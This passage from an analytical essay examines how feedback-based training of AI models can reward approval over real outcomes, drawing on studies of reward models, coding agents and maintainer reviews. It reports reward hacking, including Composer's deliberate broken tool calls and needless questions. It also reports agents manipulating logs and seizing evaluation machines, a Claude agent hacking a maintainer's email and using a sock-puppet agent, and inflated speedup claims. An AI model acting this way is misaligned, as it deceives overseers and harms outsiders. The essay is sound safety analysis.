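Companies usually train on a reward model instead of raw thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models, which was trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, for instance by asking Claude to confirm a claim or decide what the user should do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt.

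The test used best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and picks the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N gives the reward model more influence over the result. If it tended to score disempowering answers higher than others, their share of the selected answers would rise with N, and if it tended to score them lower, the share would fall. The share hardly changed. Two artificial selectors, one that always avoided disempowering answers and one that always chose them, showed how far selection could have moved it.

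This comes close to directly measuring premise 3 in a commercial reward model. The reward model didn't show the preference for risky answers that the thumbs ratings would suggest, so Anthropic's method seems safer than training on those ratings directly. But the method wouldn't remove a habit the model already had.

The prompts were not typical of real use, and the Claude model that classified the answers sometimes classified them differently when there was no apparent difference between them. Companies train on written principles and other signals besides a preference model, so the result applies to only one part of Claude's training.

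### Cursor's training on live reactions

Cursor retrains its coding model on users' reactions as often as every five hours, which goes further than what OpenAI or Anthropic describe. Jackson and colleagues explain that each cycle begins with billions of tokens of interactions with the current version. After adjusting the model, Cursor runs tests, including its own benchmark of realistic coding tasks, and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. Because the cycle is so short, the model learns almost entirely from its own recent behaviour. Training on older data would increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

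In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give base rates or margins of error, so it is hard to know how much these modest gains matter. The measures also count some hidden failures as successes, because a flawed edit can stay in the codebase when nobody has discovered the flaw.

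Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because any step between the user's reaction and the reward can contain a gap. But they argue that reward hacking will be harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and are "less forgiving", so each attempt at cheating becomes something like a bug report.

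Jackson and colleagues qualify that argument by noting that if the reward captures what users want, a model with a higher reward is better by definition. Both exploits they describe arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

Cursor's Composer had a habit of making broken tool calls on purpose. These calls may well have annoyed users, but that annoyance could not lower the reward while Cursor was discarding the examples that contained them. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether Cursor found the problem through a complaint, a chart or a developer reading transcripts.

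In the other, subtler exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it didn't write. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad edit loses 1 and a question earns nothing. Asking then scores better on average whenever the edit is more likely to fail than succeed, even if the request was clear.

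Cursor wants its agent to ask some questions, because an agent that guesses at an ambiguous request can make a mess of the work. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without intervention. Jackson and colleagues say they caught this through monitoring and then changed the reward.

It makes sense that monitoring found the decline in editing first. Each user saw only a question or two, and most such questions sound sensible, so the decline was visible only in figures from many conversations. Cursor's staff found at least one of the two exploits through their own monitoring, and the company doesn't credit users with finding either. Users' reactions may have been part of what the staff monitored, but the examples give little support to the idea that users expose such behaviour by themselves.

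Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes more of this monitoring. During training, the developers noticed that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes using only the terminal instead of its other tools. They occasionally add new rewards to correct such habits. Separate tests cover code quality and whether the model starts editing files when the user only asked a question. The textual hints that Cursor later used for Composer 2.5 also depend on a person or system first identifying a fault.

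These methods work for faults that appear in a log or patch and that a developer has thought to count. Cursor could plot editing rates because it records every edit. It could also count deleted files, but the count would not show whether one was the only copy of last year's orders.

### Estimating what nobody caught

Company records contain only problems that somebody detected, and the public sees only those the company discloses. OpenAI recognised its mistake within days, and Cursor spotted the fall in editing. An exploit that left both the ratings and the charts unchanged would not appear in either company's account. Published cases therefore can't show what share of problems companies catch.

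A second check on the same work can help estimate how many faults went unseen. Suppose automated tests find 30 faults in a batch of code, human reviewers find 20, and 10 faults are on both lists. The reviewers found a third of the faults that the tests caught. If they also found a third of all the faults, there were 60 in total, and both checks missed 20. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate is too low if both checks tend to miss the same faults, as tests and reviewers would if the problem were with a backup that isn't part of the code.

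Nobody seems to have made this calculation for coding agents, but several groups have run a second check on agents' code. Their results are useful because developers often train coding agents on automated tests, which makes the tests a kind of evaluator.

### When maintainers review code that passed its tests

The nonprofit METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, who decide whether to merge proposed changes into a project, from three open-source Python projects to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for real problems. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that grades code with automated tests, and 265 of them had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a patch.

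The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate as its baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some patches were rejected for poor style or for breaking the project's coding standards, problems that make software harder to maintain but don't stop it from working. Others damaged other code or failed to fix the original problem. These failures are more serious here because an agent trained only on the tests would have received full reward for them.

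The agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work in response to review comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the best. Maintainers also lacked some of their usual automated tools, so they may have missed faults they would normally catch.

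An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), gives more detail on what tests leave out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers examined 15 of its patches by hand and found none ready to merge. Four of these had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one had a fault in its main function. The researchers estimated that such patches would take an average of 26 minutes to fix. In several other runs, which METR excluded, the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

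Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has noted that tests from open-source projects often check for one particular solution, so valid alternatives can fail. METR had maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests and found valid work in only one of 27 problems. In that sample, at least, bad work passed the tests far more often than good work failed them.

If reviewers can say what they look for, developers can add some of it to the automatic grade. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark based on this idea, which they built with maintainers of 36 open-source projects. For each task, a maintainer wrote down what a patch must do before they would merge it. One kind of criterion, scope, checks that the patch changes only what it needs to, which directly tests for some unobserved side effects. Another runs the agent's own tests on the original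 faulty code, where they should fail. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero.

At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Newer models have since appeared, and the public leaderboard now uses version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Version 1.1 also gives a score of zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet, such as looking up the solution. Cognition, the company that made the benchmark, sells its own coding agent.

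One task shows how an expert can foresee a delayed harm. Opus 4.8 had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For longer warnings, it sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, so a test of the program's behaviour would pass. But if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer foresaw this, so they required the function to be used throughout.

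### What the maintainers miss

Maintainers also don't always see the effects of the changes they approve. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 changes in which coding agents tried to make open-source software run faster. Maintainers merged 57% of the changes they had decided on. In one example, an agent called Devin reported that it had cut a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new test, another approved the change, and they merged it 1.1 hours after Devin submitted it, though nobody reported measuring the speed again.

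The researchers ran 30 merged changes themselves. Eighteen made the program about as fast as the agent had claimed, three sped it up by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant improvement or made it slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs the tests didn't cover.

The faster sales script has this fault, because it gives a different answer whenever staff enter a refund late. Some of the 14 changes may be harmless or even improvements. The sample is small and includes only changes that came with a new or altered test. But the agents' changes had passed both the tests and the review, and researchers found the unexpected behaviour only when they compared the old and new programs on further inputs.

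Maintainers' decisions followed the agent's reputation more closely than the content of its work. Acceptance rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's track record in the same project. A good record may reflect good work, but past approval may also lead reviewers to look less carefully and miss later errors.

Better tests would make such errors more visible, but agents now write many of the tests themselves. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined 86,156 changes that agents made to test files and found that 80.2% contained weak checks or no explicit check of the result. Such a test may show that a program runs but not that its answer is right. The figure probably overstates the problem, because a test file may also contain good checks that the agent's change didn't touch. Among newly created test files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude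 Code.

It isn't clear whether maintainers reward agents for testing their work properly. In one study, strong checks made a merge more likely after adjusting for differences such as the size of the change and the popularity of the project. Before that adjustment, the merge rate was 59.7% for changes with the strongest checks and 72.6% for those with weak ones, but the well-tested changes were larger and went to more popular projects. Qi and colleagues, who looked only at attempts to speed up software, found that no kind of test improved an agent's chances of a merge.

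## Where the gap is predicted to grow

The evidence so far comes mostly from agents that worked for minutes or hours on tasks their users roughly understood. Several researchers expect the gap between approval and outcomes to widen as agents take on longer, harder and less visible work. These forecasts can't yet be compared with what happened, so they are weaker evidence than experiments, and they are most useful when they include a mechanism that researchers can test now.

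The best-known forecasts come from Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF at OpenAI. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argued that machine learning makes it much easier to reach goals that people can measure over a short time, but helps less with other goals. For example, a campaigner can use trial and error to find arguments that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob can't use it to decide whether voting for her would lead to the society he wants. Christiano expected measures such as reported crime or reported life satisfaction to diverge from what they are meant to measure as the search for strategies grew more powerful.

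Christiano went much further in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. In his lecture, reproduced in Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, but adds that no quantitative model supports any particular number. In September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In November he compared the risk to a coin flip, but only if the industry built AI as fast as it could.

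These numbers show how worried Christiano is, but they are little help in understanding feedback, since an agent can delete a backup without any wish to take control. The 2019 essay is more useful because parts of it can be compared with events. In it, Christiano predicted that people would cope for a while by recognising bad measures, improving them and adding restrictions. OpenAI did this when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, and so did Cursor when it repaired its rewards. But these events are also consistent with developers fixing such faults indefinitely. Christiano's forecast differs only later, when he expects the repairs to become too complicated for people to work out. Six changes in how agents work could bring that point closer.

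### Longer tasks with fewer ratings

Suppose one in every 1,000 of an agent's actions has a side effect that nobody notices. A 50-action task then has about a 5% chance of including at least one such action, and a 1,000-action task has about a 63% chance. If the user rates each task once, 1,000 actions receive 20 ratings when they are split into 50-action tasks, but only one when they make up a single task.

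AI systems are being given longer tasks. In his second lecture, Christiano cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take about ten hours, from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Infobae reports that AI systems did under 2% of these jobs acceptably a year earlier and now do about 40%. This shows that people can hand over longer jobs to AI, but not that those jobs cause more unnoticed harm.

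Jackson and colleagues at Cursor also expect longer tasks to make feedback clearer, though rarer. This is plausible because a user who approves ten edits one at a time may never run the finished program, while one who receives the whole program will probably try it. An agent also gains less from steps that only look useful when feedback is based on finished work. Composer's habit of asking needless questions increased its reward because that reward depended partly on individual edits. A user waiting for a finished program would have noticed that Composer hadn't delivered it.

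But some consequences still aren't visible in the finished work. The manager who rates the sales report sees the whole report, but it doesn't show the missing backup or the late refunds. Waiting a few hours to rate the work also does little to catch harms that take months to appear, which is why some researchers want to train on simulated hindsight. Longer tasks may therefore make feedback better at catching visible faults but worse at catching hidden ones. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying how often people rate the same work and counting the harm discovered later.

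### Tools that work out of the user's sight

Users can see most of what a text-only agent does, but an agent with a mail account, a payment card and a command line can change many things that never appear in its final message. Lang and colleagues' theory predicts more hidden failures with this second kind of agent, as long as the evaluator keeps trusting what they see.

Logging the agent's actions is the natural remedy, but the agent may be able to interfere with the log. Infobae reports that agents cheated on a computer security test to get a good mark, manipulating logs and attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Wiblin adds that OpenAI was testing the agents and that they took over the computers running their evaluation. A log is therefore reliable only if it is stored where the agent can't alter it.

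However, software records its own activity far more completely than most human workplaces. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that shared budgets and calendars, and scored every outcome automatically from the logs of simulated workplaces, including events that no single user saw. A developer could do something similar in training. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, a filter that read the tool calls stopped the assistant from learning to invent bookings, although it missed subtler evasions.

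The prediction depends on whether the number of things agents can change grows faster than the share of them that developers record and check. There is good evidence for the mechanism, since access to the full story accounted for most of the difference in the repaired reading experiment. The trend has much weaker support, because companies publish little about how much of an agent's activity their graders see.

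### Work that the evaluator cannot judge

At the lectures, Hinton compared supervising a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. He also warned that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended, as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. Christiano similarly told reporters that RLHF is very hard to scale and "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. He expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will therefore need AI systems to review other AI systems. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) adds that AI's ability to obscure what it is doing would make such reviews harder.

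Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment supports the prediction, since reward hacking happened faster when the judge was weaker.

Feedback from a less competent evaluator can make even an honest model worse. Suppose an answer key written by experts is right on 95% of problems, a model is right on 98%, and their mistakes are independent. The model will be right and the key wrong on 4.9% of problems, while the reverse will be true on 1.9%. More than two thirds of the marks against the model will then come from the experts' mistakes, and training on those marks would teach the model to repeat those mistakes.

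But if the experts rechecked every problem on which the model and the key differed, they would find almost all of their own mistakes and could correct the key before any training. People can often follow a correction they would not have found alone, so a more capable model can also make its evaluators more capable.

This works best for problems with a single final answer, where experts can settle a disagreement by redoing the calculation. They can't check advice about a company's strategy that way, or a design that somebody will have to maintain for ten years. The gap is therefore more likely to grow in work where checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it. AI critics can help there only if they don't make the same mistakes as the agent.

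### Harder training on the same signal

The classic study of over-optimisation is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human evaluators and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models. As they did so, the score from the large reward model rose and then fell, while the scores from the smaller ones kept rising.

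When the researchers generated N answers and picked the one with the highest score, the large model's score roughly followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × d).

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the starting model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which is ln N − (N − 1)/N when developers pick the best of N answers. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, quality peaks when developers pick the best of about 12 answers and returns to its starting level when they pick the best of about 1,400. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve.

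Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Both remedies bring a reward model closer to the evaluator's approval, and in this experiment the evaluator was right by definition. The experiment therefore measures the gap between a reward model and approval, not the gap between approval and outcome. Later work found similar declines in direct preference optimisation. Kenton and colleagues' study is more relevant to the gap between approval and outcome, because their judge's own mistakes caused the fall in accuracy.

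Such curves don't show whether the model has learned a few narrow tricks or begun to work out what its grader rewards. In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The post, from OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research, calls this *reward-seeking* and describes a way to measure it.

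The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded a compact style of Python code called list comprehensions, while the developers preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the copies write list comprehensions:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the developers prefer them.

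If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model unaffected by either preference would have a gap of zero, and one that followed its developers' preference would have a negative gap. The comparison rules out some simpler explanations, such as the documents merely reminding the model that list comprehensions exist.

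The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. The grader gap tended to grow during training. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the gaps stayed small. The method also passed a check on models with known habits. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack, and that version had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

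Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because every leading company is increasing its use of reinforcement learning and models are becoming more aware of their situation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the study, explains that more training may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. But the trend comes from one training run of a model that is now old, before it had any safety training.

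Tests of newer models are more encouraging. The security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents exploited flaws in scoring instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios and 4.1% for two recent Claude models. The rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were 50.9% and 62.8%, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. Some of the most capable models cheat the least, so heavy training need not lead to frequent cheating. The results are less reassuring about faults that graders can't see, since a benchmark counts only the cheating it detects. A reward-seeking model might also behave well because it suspects it is being tested.

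Training can also improve a model's behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training had not covered, and the gains lasted under adversarial pressure. The prediction that the gap will grow should therefore apply to harder training on a flawed signal, not to reinforcement learning in general.

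In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues published an Anthropic study in which they deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst flawed tasks they could find. The resulting model cheated readily on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary model on safety tests unrelated to hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

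If this result holds for other models, it is good news for people who use an assistant in ordinary conversation. It is less reassuring where companies train on users' live reactions, because users are then grading ordinary work too. An agent that learned to treat each user as a grader might behave in ordinary work as it does in tests. Nobody has published an experiment on whether that happens.

### Harm to people who give no feedback

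People who rate an agent mostly judge what it did for them. In an outpatient clinic with no free appointments, an agent might get an urgent patient seen today by moving someone else's routine visit, but fail to find that person a new date. The urgent patient would rate the agent just as highly as if it had rebooked the routine visit.

Paliskara and colleagues simulated a clinic like this, along with a shared computing budget, a queue for software changes, and group orders and bookings. They compared a single agent that served everybody with teams in which each person had their own agent. The teams did worse for the group in all four settings. In the clinic, success meant that the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. When information about patients arrived in several calls, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 92.6% of cases as a single agent and 56.9% as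 a team. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 84.6% and 70.2%. When each patient's information came in a single call, the gap nearly closed for three of the five models.

In the group orders and bookings, one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request.

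The shared computing budget is a closer parallel to premise 4. Agents built on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without their consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work than other runs of the same scenario, so a developer who rewarded agents for the total value of the work would tend to encourage them to interfere with other people's jobs.

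However, the study measured outcomes, not ratings, and nobody trained the agents on feedback from their users. Much of the damage did not come from favouring one user over another. In computing teams of 16, only 10% of the agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 did anything. In the group orders and bookings, other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that completed the purchase, but the request arrived in time in only 47% to 67% of cases.

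Feedback might also go to the wrong agent. A person who asked for a side dish and received a full meal would probably complain to their own agent, even if that agent had passed on the request correctly and another agent had changed the order. Training on the complaint would then correct an agent that had made no mistake.

Christiano's lecture used a more serious case, from a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent based on Claude submitted malicious code to a software project, then tried to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. According to Field, it set up a second agent that posed as a user of the product and supported the request. The first agent also hacked the maintainer's email. The maintainer was an outsider who had no part in grading the agent.

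The best reply to this prediction is that outsiders can be protected without giving ratings. In the simulated clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told each agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. Success for teams of Opus 5 agents rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. In the group orders, a check built into the software stopped agents from paying before they had read their messages. When failed cases were rerun with this check, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73.1% of the time, compared with 45.5% without it. But somebody had to know what was going wrong before writing the rule or building the check, and when agents meet by chance on the open internet, there may be nobody who knows.

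### Harm spread thinly over many interactions

A shopping assistant might recommend products that cost 20 cents more than others that are just as good. No customer would complain about 20 cents, or even find out. With ten million purchases a day, customers would lose two million euros daily.

*What failure looks like* describes the same pattern across a whole society. Companies, police forces and governments keep improving the numbers that people watch, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Informed people may disagree about whether things are getting better or worse, partly because many people will be getting richer. That makes the forecast hard to test, since one would expect a lack of alarm both if it were right and if nothing were wrong.

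Low rates of serious misconduct add up in the same way. Gray Swan warns that agents get many chances to cheat each day, so even a small rate leads to frequent dishonest acts. If 10,000 agents each had 100 such chances a day and cheated at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%, they would cheat 8,000 times a day. The real figure would probably be lower, because the benchmark's scenarios are designed to offer chances to cheat. Sharma and colleagues estimated in a similar way how many conversations a day could severely distort users' beliefs, but they started from a rate found in real use.

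Yet a harm too small for any user to notice can be easy for a company to measure. Suppose prices typically vary by 30 euros, and the assistant's owner compares a million purchases made with the assistant's recommendations to a million made with neutral ones. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 4 cents between the two average prices, so a 20-cent difference would stand out. Cursor's staff noticed the fall in Composer's editing through this kind of monitoring.

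The comparison works only if someone thinks to measure what customers pay for equally good products and has a reason to act on the result. A shop that earns more when customers buy the more expensive product may have no such reason. Effects on people's judgement or relationships are even harder to quantify, and once almost everyone uses similar assistants, there may be no unaffected group left for comparison.

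Some alignment researchers also doubt that such harm could become permanent by itself. A society that eventually noticed the harm could change what it measures, unless powerful AI systems worked to prevent the change. The danger would then come mainly from AI systems seeking power, which people might be more likely to notice.

### Observations that would refute the predictions

Researchers could test most of these predictions on tasks with known outcomes, provided they check for harm separately from the feedback used in training.

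| Condition | Predicted direction of the gap | Strength of the evidence | Observation that would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks with fewer ratings | Wider for side effects and delayed harms; perhaps narrower for faults visible in finished work | Weak, and mostly argument | Agents rated once per long task cause no more hidden harm per hour of work than agents rated often |
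| Tools out of the user's sight | Wider, unless the evaluator gets reliable records | Good for the mechanism, weak for the trend | Agents whose evaluators see only the final message cause no more hidden harm than agents whose evaluators read full records |
| Work beyond the evaluator's competence | Wider where answers are hard to check | Moderate; most of it comes from AI judges | Evaluators without extra help accept no larger share of wrong answers as models pull further ahead of them |
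| Harder training on the same signal | Narrower at first, then wider | Good in controlled experiments, mixed for the newest models | Real quality keeps rising with approval however long training on a flawed signal continues |
| Harm to people who give no feedback | Wider | Moderate that the harm occurs, weak that feedback causes it | Training only on users' ratings does not increase harm to others, even where such harm helps the user |
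| Harm spread thinly | Wider in users' ratings; companies may still detect it in totals | Weak | Users' feedback corrects many small harms as quickly as a few large ones with the same total cost |
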